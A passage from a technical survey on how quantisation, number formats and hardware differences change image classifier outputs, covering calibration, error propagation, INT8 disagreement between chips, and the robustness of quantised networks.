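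The simplest scheme, per-tensor quantisation, uses one step size for all the weights in a layer. Per-channel quantisation gives each filter its own step size, so a filter with small weights gets a smaller one. This adds little computation, because each filter produces a separate sum and the chip can rescale it at the end. Activations usually share one step size per layer. If each input channel had its own, the terms within a sum would have different step sizes, and the chip could no longer add them as plain integers.

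Unlike weights, which are known in advance, activations depend on the input image, so engineers choose activation ranges by running sample images through the network. This is called calibration. Max calibration uses the largest value that appears, percentile calibration ignores a small share of extreme values, and entropy calibration looks for the range that best preserves the overall distribution. Wu, Judd and colleagues compared these methods in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), using networks whose weights were quantised per channel. Inception v4, a large ImageNet network, scored 79.7% in FP32 and 79.6% in INT8 with entropy calibration, but only 0.12% with max calibration, presumably because of outliers. ResNet-50 scored between 75.7% and 76.1% with every method.

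The choice of calibration images also affects a quantised network's predictions. Rane built an INT8 version of ResNet-50 twice with the same software but a different set of 256 calibration images. The two versions disagreed on 3.44% of test images, almost as often as INT8 disagreed with the FP32 original.

All of this takes place after training, so engineers call it post-training quantisation. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the numbers during training, or during a short extra round of it, so that the network can adapt. This is difficult because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Training programs therefore treat the slope of the rounding function as 1 within the range. They also keep the weights in floating point, so that small updates can add up until a weight rounds to the next step. With extra training about a tenth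 as long as the original, Wu and colleagues brought every network they tested to within 1% of its FP32 accuracy.

### Number formats compared

A floating-point number has an exponent, so the step between neighbouring numbers shrinks along with the value. An integer grid has the same step everywhere, so it stores small values with less relative precision. The table gives the largest rounding error, half a step, as a percentage of the value.

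| Format | At the top of the range | For a value ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000006% | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| INT8, symmetric | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| INT4, symmetric | 7.1% | 71% |

FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits. FP16 is more precise but can't represent values above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers about the same range as FP32. TF32 is a mode of NVIDIA chips that rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications but keeps the sums in FP32. A common four-bit floating-point format has only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 before scaling, so its steps are finer than INT4's near zero and coarser near the top of its range.

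Strict FP32 changed none of the 7,854 decisions in Rane's tests. When Rane converted ResNet-50 to coarser formats with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, TF32 changed one decision, FP16 changed ten and INT8 changed about 640. FP16 changed more decisions than TF32 despite equal precision, possibly because it also stores results in 16 bits. TensorRT allows TF32 by default, so engineers who believe they are using FP32 may be using TF32.

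### How the error travels through the layers

If the rounding errors in the weights are independent with variance $s^2/12$, as in the earlier model of pixel rounding, much of the error cancels in long sums. An ordinary convolution with 64 input channels and 3 by 3 filters adds 576 products. If the inputs are similar in size, the combined effect of the weight errors is only about $\sqrt{576} = 24$ times the effect of one.

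The model works when values are spread smoothly over many steps and nothing is clipped. It fails when a filter's weights are all smaller than half a step, because they all round to zero. Each error then exactly cancels its weight, which removes the filter. The model also overstates the error in activations that ReLU has set to zero, because the quantiser stores zero exactly.

Another failure comes from the fact that weight errors don't change from picture to picture. If quantisation changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, its average output shifts by

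$$\mathbb E[\hat y] - \mathbb E[y] = \Delta W\, \mathbb E[x].$$

Activations after ReLU are never negative and usually average above zero, so quantising a filter's weights usually shifts its average output. If the errors in the weights add up to a positive number, the outputs will tend to be too high on every picture. Nagel and colleagues measured the effect of this shift in a MobileNetV2 whose accuracy had fallen from 71.72% to 0.12% in INT8. Subtracting the average shift from each layer's output, with no other correction, raised accuracy to 52.02%.

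The direction of the rounding errors matters at least as much as their size. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value minimises the error in that weight, but the errors can still add up to a large change in a layer's output. In ResNet-18, rounding every weight to the nearest 4-bit value reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 24.0%. AdaRound, which rounds some weights to the farther neighbouring value when this keeps the layer's output closer to the original, reached 68.6% on the same network.

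Later layers may shrink or amplify an error. As a simple model, suppose that each of 50 layers adds an independent error of the same size and multiplies the errors it receives by $g$. The error at the output, measured in units of one layer's error, is then

$$\sqrt{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{98}}.$$

This is 2.3 for $g = 0.9$, 7.1 for $g = 1$ and 256 for $g = 1.1$, so a modest change in how much layers amplify or shrink errors can determine whether the network still works after quantisation.

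Yun and Wong (2021) observed both patterns in *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?*, which tracked the squared error layer by layer in two ImageNet networks. In VGG-19, an older network with ordinary convolutions, the error rose and then fell. In MobileNetV1, it stayed generally high and jumped near the end. The networks scale their inputs differently, so the shapes of the error curves can be compared, but not the sizes of the errors.

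Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, studied the much smaller errors that arise from running a 12-layer FP32 network with two kernels. On average, the results agreed to fewer than 3 of the 23 stored fraction bits after the first layer, but to about 15 at the output. They attribute the recovery to later steps such as ReLU and max-pooling, which discard many small differences.

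Requantisation can also remove or enlarge a difference between two values. With a step of 0.02, the values 0.3399 and 0.3401 both become 0.34, but 0.3499 becomes 0.34 and 0.3501 becomes 0.36. The difference of 0.0002 disappears in the first pair and grows a hundredfold in the second.

It is hard to attribute the changed decisions to any single kind of operation. Rane took images whose decisions had changed in INT8 and returned one type of operation at a time to floating point. In ResNet-50, doing this for the additions that merge two branches of the network corrected the most decisions, 61%, but just recalibrating with different images corrected 41%. In a vision transformer, by contrast, *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces the loss of accuracy to the linear layers. Using INT8 for these alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 percentage points,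 and using it for the other operations as well lowered it no further.

### Why compact networks break

MobileNet and EfficientNet save computation with depthwise convolutions, in which each filter is applied to only one input channel. A 3 by 3 depthwise filter has nine weights, so rounding errors average out far less than in a sum of 576 products. The filters in one layer can also have very different ranges, which is a serious problem if they share a quantisation step.

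Batch normalisation makes the mismatch worse. During training it rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Before deployment, engineers usually fold these operations into the weights to save time, which multiplies each filter by its own constant. Suppose two filters have weights of up to 0.5, and folding multiplies one by 50 and the other by 0.1, so that their largest weights become 25 and 0.05. A shared 8-bit grid then needs a step of about 0.2, so every weight in the second filter rounds to zero.

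Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, measured the accuracy loss with INT8 weights and activations. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison with only the weights in INT8, after folding. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Measured by | FP32 | One step per layer | One step per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Krishnamoorthi | 70.9 | 0.1 | 70.3 |
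| MobileNetV2 | Krishnamoorthi | 71.9 | 0.1 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Krishnamoorthi | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | Wu and colleagues | 71.9 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Wu and colleagues | 76.9 | 12.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Wu and colleagues | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.1 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve an accuracy of 0.1%. Without folding, EfficientNet-B0 kept an accuracy of 76.7% even with one step size per layer, which suggests that the spread of weights between filters caused the collapse in its accuracy.

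The two results for MobileNetV2 are very different, so the design alone doesn't determine the outcome. Krishnamoorthi also quantised the activations, but found that almost all the loss came from the weights. The two trained versions of the network may have had different ranges. Yun and Wong found that training details matter a good deal. One small depthwise network lost 12% of its CIFAR-10 accuracy in INT8 when training started from one kind of random weights, and 42% when it started from another. Small size alone doesn't cause a collapse either, since the tiny MCUNet lost almost no accuracy from INT8 in the *SysNoise* tests.

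A repair called cross-layer equalisation gives more evidence that the fault lies in how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so an engineer can shrink one filter's weights and enlarge the matching weights in the next layer without changing what the network computes. Nagel and colleagues used this to even out the weight ranges in the MobileNetV2 whose accuracy had fallen to 0.12%. The FP32 accuracy barely changed, from 71.72% to 71.70%, but the INT8 accuracy rose to 69.91%.

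Quantising activations can lower accuracy even when each filter has its own step. Wu and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B0 with INT8 activations and measured only 22.3% accuracy under max calibration and 72.1% under entropy calibration. Accuracy recovered to 76.4% when they left the ten most sensitive of its 82 layers in floating point, and to 77.0% when they trained the network further with simulated rounding.

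Standard software still does not prevent these failures. In November 2026 Rane followed the documented INT8 recipes of four conversion tools, all of which use a separate step for each filter. ResNet-50 lost between 0.15 and 1.86 percentage points of accuracy, MobileNetV3 between 2.57 and 55.35, and EfficientNet-B0 between 9.33 and 84.25. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) also found MobileNetV3 more vulnerable than ResNet-18 or EfficientNet-Lite, a simplified EfficientNet. It associates the weakness with hard-swish, the function that MobileNetV3 uses in place of ReLU in many layers. Rane's repair test fits this explanation, since returning the multiplications in hard-swish and a related component to floating point repaired 61% of MobileNetV3's flips, while recalibration repaired 31%.

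### Which pictures and classes change

A small average loss of accuracy can hide larger changes in particular classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for each compression method and compared them with 30 uncompressed ones. They tested quantisation and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. They checked whether accuracy on each ImageNet class had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

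| ResNet-50 version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a different majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8 weights and activations | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The last column shows how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common label among the 30 compressed networks than among the 30 uncompressed ones.

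The evidence that compression harms some classes more than others is strong for heavy pruning but weaker for quantisation. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as significant if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would meet that threshold even if compression had no effect. The 58 classes for FP16 are close to that number, but the 119 for INT8 are harder to explain by chance.

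FP16 appears to change 4% of the majority labels, but Rane found that it changed only 0.13% of ResNet-50's decisions when both versions came from the same trained network. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate population of networks for each method, so most of the 2,019 label changes probably reflect chance differences between training runs.

Their human study covers images affected by pruning, but it helps explain which images are unstable. The 85 volunteers examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones had changed label. Of the images that had, 44% required a choice between closely related classes, compared with 9% of the others. They were also more likely to show several objects (59% compared with 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% compared with 9%). Blur and similar damage were about equally common in both groups.

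Rane later tested quantisation more directly, using the original network's probability margins. In ResNet-50, a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the conversion tool. In DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, 84% of the flips from one tool were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins. This agrees with the human study, since closely related classes and multiple objects are likely to produce near ties.

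Rane had wrongly predicted that margins would locate the flips for every recipe. For EfficientNet-B0 the corresponding figure was only 63% to 84%, because a badly damaged network also changes its answers to pictures it had classified confidently.

### How quantisation differs from an attack

An attacker changes one picture and leaves the network alone. Quantisation changes the weights once, by $\Delta W$, and then rounds the activations as each picture passes through. If $m(x)$ is the logit margin of picture $x$ and the weight errors are small, they change the margin by approximately

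$$\Delta W \cdot \nabla_W\, m(x),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_W\, m(x)$ measures how sensitive the margin is to each weight. An attacker lines up the perturbation with the corresponding gradient for the pixels. In ordinary quantisation, engineers settle $\Delta W$ before the picture arrives, without reference to that picture's gradient. Most pictures with a comfortable margin therefore keep their labels, even though nearly every weight has changed.

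However, the same weight error $\Delta W$ affects every picture, so its effects can be systematic, like the average shifts in MobileNetV2. When quantisation removes whole filters, the small-error approximation no longer applies, and the damage can be as great as from a successful attack. Unlike an attack, this collapse shows up in an ordinary accuracy test.

Dynamic quantisation is a partial exception, because it chooses the activation settings separately for each picture while the weights stay fixed. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (Frank and Ardis, 2025) explored how severe the resulting failures can be. Networks were trained together with a small program that picked the number of bits for each layer and picture and was rewarded for causing errors. In several cases accuracy fell by 10% to 65%, compared with less than 2% for network-program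 pairs trained to be robust. Because these failures were induced deliberately, the results show that they are possible but don't measure how often ordinary systems fail.

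## The same model on different chips

Two chips running the same model on the same picture can produce slightly different scores. In floating point, this usually happens because the chips add numbers in a different order. These differences are very common but almost never change a decision. In INT8, the sums are normally exact, and differences tend to arise when the chips round each total back to 8 bits. Some pairs of chips agree perfectly in INT8, while others disagree on about 4% of decisions.

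### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is not associative. Because the computer rounds after each step, $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$, whereas the two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit. It calculates (7 + 4) − 5 as 5, because 11 rounds to 10, but 7 + (4 − 5) as 6.

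FP32 has the same problem on a finer scale. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore leaves it unchanged, and so does adding another 1. If the computer adds the two ones first, the total is 16,777,218.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, a study of attacks that exploit such differences, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squares of all the entries in a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994, one FP32 step below 1, and an NVIDIA H100 returned 0.99999905, 16 steps below. The results differed because the software chose a different matrix-multiplication kernel for each GPU, and the kernels grouped the 10,000 terms differently.

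### What changes the order

Processors save time by handling several numbers with one instruction, a technique called SIMD. A 128-bit instruction adds four FP32 numbers at once, and a 512-bit instruction adds 16. The processor keeps several running totals and combines them at the end. If it adds one FP32 number at a time, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216. With two running totals, it computes (16,777,216 + 1) + (1 + 1) and gets 16,777,218. Some processors also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

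The number of cores matters too, because software divides a layer among the cores and then adds up their partial results. With more cores, each gets a smaller piece of work, which may be too small for the widest instructions.

GPUs can differ in the method they use to compute a convolution as well as in the order of operations. One method rearranges the picture into a large matrix and multiplies it by the filters. Winograd's method transforms the picture and the filters so that fewer multiplications are needed, and a third method uses Fourier transforms. All three would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the transforms in the last two add extra rounding steps.

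Batch size, the number of pictures the chip processes together, can also change the order of operations. Möller and colleagues processed one picture at a time in their main experiments to avoid this effect. They also found that dividing an A100 into virtual GPUs changed the results of some networks, even though the hardware was the same. ResNet-18 gave identical results either way.

### Variation between machines and between runs

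Schlögl and colleagues call a computation deterministic if one machine always produces the same output from the same input, and consistent if all machines produce the same output as each other from that input. In their tests with TensorFlow, computations were deterministic on every CPU, but 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied between runs.

The variation came from the way TensorFlow chose a convolution method. Before processing the first image, it timed each candidate once on random data and picked the fastest. A brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which method it picked. In 33 runs of one network on an NVIDIA P100, TensorFlow used six sequences of methods, which produced four distinct outputs. TensorFlow has a setting that always takes the first available method, but different GPUs can still produce different outputs because they support different methods.

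Parallel scheduling can also cause variation between runs. A GPU runs thousands of small tasks, called threads, at the same time. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran operations from the PyTorch library 10,000 times on an H100. Only a handful varied, mainly cumulative sums, additions to scattered positions in an array, and the transposed convolutions that enlarge a grid. They do not list ordinary convolutions, which perform most of the computation in many image classifiers, among the operations that varied.

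CPU results can also vary between runs. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues calculated one sum ten times on a CPU without fixing the order of addition, they got five different totals, which differed from about the sixteenth digit. With a fixed order, all ten totals were the same. So Schlögl and colleagues got deterministic CPU results because of how TensorFlow collected its partial sums, and other software may behave differently.

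| Cause | What it changes | Where the variation appears |
|---|---|---|
| SIMD width | Number of running totals | Between machines |
| Number of cores | Division of the work | Between machines |
| Choice of GPU convolution method | Formula and rounding steps | Between machines, sometimes between runs |
| Atomic additions | Order in which results arrive | Between runs |
| Batch size | Kernel and grouping of terms | Between batches of different sizes |

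Adding numbers in a fixed order can take little extra time. For a plain sum, the fastest repeatable method that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested took 0.2% longer than atomic additions on one NVIDIA GPU and 4.5% longer on another, and on an AMD GPU a repeatable method was the fastest. But for additions to scattered positions, the repeatable version took more than 12 times as long. The researchers recommend chips that fix the timing of every operation in advance, such as those made by Groq, where some of them work.

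The same study tested the common assumption that this variation follows a Gaussian distribution. The assumption held when groups of threads first combined their own results in a fixed order, but the distribution was clearly not Gaussian when every thread added directly to the shared total.

### Equivalence classes and remaining precision

Schlögl and colleagues ran the same trained networks on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. They grouped configurations whose outputs were identical to the last bit into equivalence classes. With exact arithmetic, each network would have a single class, but they found up to 26. The CPUs formed between 3 and 16 classes, depending on the network, and the GPUs between 8 and 10. No two GPUs shared a class, so the output alone was enough to identify the GPU.

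Among CPUs with two cores, the classes closely matched SIMD capabilities. Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors formed one class. Haswell and Broadwell, which have 256-bit instructions, formed a second, and Skylake and Cascade Lake, which have 512-bit instructions, formed a third. Ice Lake, which has additional 512-bit instructions, formed a fourth, and the two AMD families shared the fifth. With 16 cores, these five classes merged into three because each core's share of the work was too small for the wider instructions.

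The number of classes doesn't show how far apart the outputs are, so Schlögl and colleagues measure this with remaining precision, the number of leading fraction bits that two results have in common. FP32 stores 23 fraction bits, so identical numbers have a remaining precision of 23. The A100 and H100 results for the matrix above share 19 bits. A layer's remaining precision is the lowest among all its values.

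A small difference can produce a low score. For example, 1.5 and the FP32 number just below it share no leading fraction bits, just as 2,000 and 1,999 share no leading digits. The score is also relative, so a tiny absolute error in a value near zero can reduce it sharply.

On 14 CPU configurations, a version of ResNet-18 produced nine classes in FP32 but, unexpectedly, only three in 16-bit floating point and four in 64-bit. The 16-bit version produced fewer because coarse rounding hides many small differences. In the 64-bit version, the weights still had only FP32 precision, so the sums had spare digits and needed less rounding.

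### Different bits, same decision

These differences rarely change the predicted class. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared the standard kernels in ONNX Runtime with those of Google's XNNPACK library, running their 12-layer FP32 network on the same ARM processor, a Cortex-A76. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test photographs, but the predicted class did not change on any of them.

On average, two versions of a logit agree to 15 fraction bits. At that level of agreement, two versions of a logit between 8 and 16 differ by less than 0.00025. By the rule in the first section, an error this small can change a decision only if the logit margin is below 0.0005, and few photographs have a margin that small.

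In this experiment, the outputs depended on the choice of kernel but not on the chip. With the standard kernels, the FP32 outputs were bit-identical on three generations of ARM processor, the Cortex-A53, A72 and A76.

Shin also found no changed decisions in FP32 across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five pairs of processors. The paper calls these predictions "bit-identical" but compares only the top class, so the underlying scores may well have differed. These results agree with Rane's strict FP32 tests and with the processor comparison in the phone experiment. Schlögl and colleagues also describe label changes on natural pictures as rare.

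Small score differences can still affect other software that uses the scores. If a program rejects pictures whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, the few pictures very close to that threshold may be accepted on one chip and rejected on another. An automated test that expects exactly the same digits will fail on some machines.

### Exact sums and the rounding that follows

A quantised layer adds integers, and its 32-bit total is normally exact, so the order of addition does not affect the result.

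Requantisation then turns the exact total $T$ into an 8-bit value for the next layer:

$$q = \text{round}(T \times M), \qquad M = \frac{s_w\, s_x}{s_{\text{out}}},$$

where $s_w$, $s_x$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the step sizes of the weights, the inputs and the output. Suppose that the total is 1160 and $M$ is 0.0125. The product is 14.5, exactly halfway between two integers. A kernel that rounds halves to the nearest even number returns 14, and one that rounds halves away from zero returns 15.

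Kernels can disagree even without an exact tie. To avoid floating point, some store $M$ as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. With a denominator of 65,536, the closest fraction to 0.0125 is 819/65,536. The result is then 14.496, which rounds to 14 under either rule. Kernels that use floating point can multiply the total by $s_w$ and $s_x$ in either order, which may change the intermediate rounding.

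A disagreement of one 8-bit step is 0.8% of the largest value that symmetric INT8 can represent, which is large compared with errors in FP32. Most INT8 values are the same on both kernels, but the few that differ can noticeably affect later layers.

The clearest evidence for this mechanism comes from language models. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) compared two INT8 kernels on a single GPU and traced the differences to the steps after the exact sum. According to Shin's summary, each kernel reproduced its own text exactly, but the two never generated the same sequence.

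### An apparent conflict over INT8

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether INT8 decisions stay the same on different chips. In one, Shin ran a single quantised ResNet-50 file, with fixed step sizes, on several processors and counted how often their top classes matched for 1,000 photographs. The processors included the Jetson, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, and the DX-M1, a specialised AI chip.

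| Pair of processors | INT8 kernels | Same class in FP32 | Same class in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU (Cortex-A78AE) and Cortex-A76 | Same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76 | Different | 1,000 | 965 |
| Cortex-A53 and Intel Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Cortex-A76 and Intel Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| DX-M1 and Cortex-A76 | Different, with different step sizes | – | 939 |

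Shin concludes that two processors agree on every decision if they use the same integer kernel, and disagree on about 4% if they don't. Comparing accuracy would miss most of this disagreement, because the Jetson GPU scores 76.2% and its CPU 75.0%. If a car ran the same network on two different chips and compared the answers as a safety check, these disagreements would make about one picture in 25 look like a fault.

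Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differences between processors in INT8. Their small network gave bit-identical outputs on the Cortex-A53, A72 and A76. They then ran two full-sized networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on the A72 and A76 with TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices. The two processors gave identical outputs for all 500 ImageNet photographs. Quantisation changed 40 of MobileNetV2's decisions and 34 of ResNet50V2's, and it changed them for the same photographs on both processors.

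The two studies seem to contradict each other on the Cortex-A53 and A76, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Shin | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, small network | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | 12 layers | MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 |
| Software on A53 | ONNX Runtime 1.17.1 | ONNX Runtime 1.26 | Not tested |
| Software on A76 | ONNX Runtime 1.28.0 | ONNX Runtime 1.21 | TensorFlow Lite with XNNPACK |
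| What they compared | Top class | Every output bit | Every output bit |
| A53 and A76 in INT8 | 965 of 1,000 agree | All identical | Not tested |

The software version is one possible explanation, since only the A53 used version 1.17.1 in Shin's study. Shin points out that FP32 decisions agreed across all three versions, but the developers could have changed the INT8 kernels without affecting FP32. Version differences are less likely to explain the disagreement between the Intel processor and the A76, because the Jetson CPU used the same version as the Intel processor (1.23.2) and agreed perfectly with the A76.

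The timings also hint that the two studies used different kernels on the A53. INT8 made ResNet-50 1.65 times slower than FP32 in Shin's test, but made the small network about 1.3 times faster in the other study. The different networks could also explain this gap, because the time needed to convert numbers to and from 8 bits depends on the layers.

Network size may matter as well. The small network requantises its numbers only nine times, including the input, so two slightly different rounding rules have few chances to produce different results, while ResNet-50 has more than 50 convolutions. Size doesn't explain why the large networks matched on the A72 and A76. XNNPACK seems to have used different kernels on the two processors, since INT8 was five times faster than FP32 on the A76 but no faster on the A72. The two kernels may add in different ways but round their totals by the same rule.

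Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also report that the 32-bit sums inside the networks matched, but they may have compared stored weights and biases instead, which would match on any chip. For MobileNetV2, the check covered 53 arrays of 8-bit numbers and 54 of 32-bit numbers, and the network has 53 layers with stored weights and biases. The finding that the final outputs were identical doesn't depend on this check.

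#### Saturation on Intel processors

Some differences on Intel processors may come from saturation, which means cutting off a sum at the largest number that can be stored. Older Intel processors have an instruction that multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and stores the sum of the products in 16 bits. If the sum exceeds 32,767, the instruction returns 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the instruction returns 32,767. The result therefore depends on which products the kernel pairs. Newer Intel processors can add the products directly to a 32-bit total, as ARM processors do.

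Shin's Core i9 lacks the newer instruction, so saturation could explain part of its disagreement with the ARM processors. Shin did not test this, and saturation on Intel processors can't explain why the A53 and A76, both ARM processors, disagree with each other. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra call saturation the root cause of INT8 differences on Intel-type processors, but they ran experiments only on ARM processors. Saturation also can't explain the classes that Schlögl and colleagues found, because those came from floating-point arithmetic, which has no saturation step.

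#### Step sizes that are powers of two

Shin also tested a possible remedy. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) restricts every step size to a power of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent and normally adds no rounding error, so the order of the multiplications no longer affects the result. Shin reports that this made the two kernels on Chen's GPU agree exactly. When Shin applied the restriction to ResNet-50, the number of photographs on which the A76 and the Core i9 agreed fell from 958 to 919 with step sizes rounded to the nearest power of two, and to 869 with step sizes rounded up to the next one.

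The coarser steps increased the typical difference between the two processors' logits by a factor of 2.35 in one case and 4.34 in the other. But the number of near ties in rounding stayed about the same, at 41 before the change and 45 and 36 after it, so different rules for rounding halves, as in the example of 14.5, don't seem to explain the extra disagreements.

A 4% disagreement is surprisingly large for rounding differences alone. About the same share of decisions changed when Rane converted ResNet-50 from FP32 to INT8. The software may also have merged layers differently on each processor, which would remove some rounding steps on one but not the other. Shin measured only inputs and outputs, so the cause is unknown.

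#### What would resolve it

A direct test would run Shin's ResNet-50 file on the A53 and the A76 with the same version of ONNX Runtime, and then on the A53 with versions 1.17.1 and 1.28.0. If the A53's decisions changed with the version, the software would account for at least part of the disagreement. If they didn't, researchers could then compare the layers one by one. Different 32-bit totals in the first layer that disagrees would suggest that the disagreement starts in the sums, while equal totals followed by different 8-bit values would suggest that it starts in requantisation. Researchers would also need to record which kernel ran, because Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested XNNPACK from ONNX Runtime and got the standard kernels instead, with no error message.

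### Chips from other manufacturers

Larger errors appear when a chip's software ignores part of the model or contains faults. Shin sent the quantised ResNet-50 to a Qualcomm chip, whose software ignored the supplied step sizes without reporting an error. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, compared with 73.5% when Qualcomm's own tool quantised the network. The DX-M1's software rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because a broken model can't go into use unnoticed.

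In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared AI chips from five manufacturers. They built 100,000 artificial models by joining random pieces of about 4,000 real ones and gave each model the same random inputs on every chip. Of these models, 87,840 ran on all five. Outputs differed noticeably from those on an NVIDIA H200 for 0.2% of the models on an AMD chip, 0.4% on an Intel chip, 5.1% on a Huawei chip and 14.1% on an Apple Mac.

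These percentages count models rather than pictures, so they are not flip rates, and the inputs were random numbers. A model counted as different if any output value differed by more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value, whether or not a decision would have changed. Random combinations also use rare operations more often than ordinary classifiers do.

Many of the differences came from faults rather than rounding. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations on the Huawei chip and 11 on the Mac, including one on the Mac where adding a very wide border to an array could overwrite the data inside it. The chips also handled invalid results differently. Some operations on the Mac replaced "not a number", the code for an undefined result, with zero and gave no warning, which can keep a failure from showing up in later layers. On the Mac and Huawei chips, compiling models in PyTorch to make them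 run faster changed the output of about 1.1% of the models whose outputs had previously matched on all five chips.

### Medical models on several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs at once. Each GPU may calculate part of a sum, and the software then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The medical study by Wang and colleagues compared models on a single GPU with the same models on two or four.

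The largest natural effect was in a medical language model, which gave different answers to about 25% of questions from one collection and 46% from another when it ran on two GPUs instead of one. These rates are a poor guide to how often an image classifier's labels would change, because a classifier makes a single decision. A language model generates text piece by piece, so one changed word can alter everything after it.

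For images, Wang and colleagues searched for a small change to each picture, of at most 0.03 per pixel value, that left the single-GPU answer correct but made the answer on several GPUs wrong. They succeeded for 21% to 27% of pictures with ResNet-18 and for 38% to 43% with RCLIP, another medical image model. For models that answer questions about pictures, the success rate ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the model and the software.

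These figures show that a small, chosen change to many of the pictures is enough to make the two systems disagree. The study did not report how often the systems give ordinary medical pictures different labels. The rates for ResNet-18 are compatible with natural flips being rare, because the search deliberately moves each picture towards a near tie.

Wang and colleagues then identified the layers that enlarged the differences most and ran only those in higher precision, such as FP32. With two GPUs, this reduced the search's success rate to zero for ResNet-18 and to at most 1% for RCLIP. The average success rate across all 16 combinations of model and software fell from 56% to 21%. However, one question-answering model still gave conflicting answers for 86% of pictures.

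## Whether robustness to attack and robustness to noise go together

If decision boundaries were flat, moving a boundary further from a picture would protect the picture from both attacks and random noise. Results for real networks are less consistent. Quantised networks often appear harder to attack than their 32-bit originals, yet they do worse on corrupted pictures. Training against attacks can seem to make a network more or less sensitive to a change of resizing method, depending on the measure. Weak attacks and mismatched comparisons explain much of this inconsistency.

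### Quantised networks under three kinds of perturbation

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) took four trained ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M) and trained each one further with its numbers rounded to 2, 4, 6 or 8 bits. They used three methods of quantisation-aware training. DoReFa clips activations to a fixed range before rounding them, PACT learns where to clip, and LSQ learns the step size. Twelve of the 48 combinations of network, method and bit width failed to learn, nine of them at 2 bits.

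The researchers used the fast gradient sign method; projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the limit; and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients. They also tested with the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C, sequences of frames in which a corruption changes gradually, and fourteen decoding and resizing options from ImageNet-S. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 with LSQ. Values are in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the fourteen options in percentage points.

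| Bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under all attacks | Accuracy on corruptions | Label changes between frames | System-noise spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6 | 25.3 | 3.0 | 40.4 | 7.2 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 40.1 | 7.9 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 77.4 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 1.62 |
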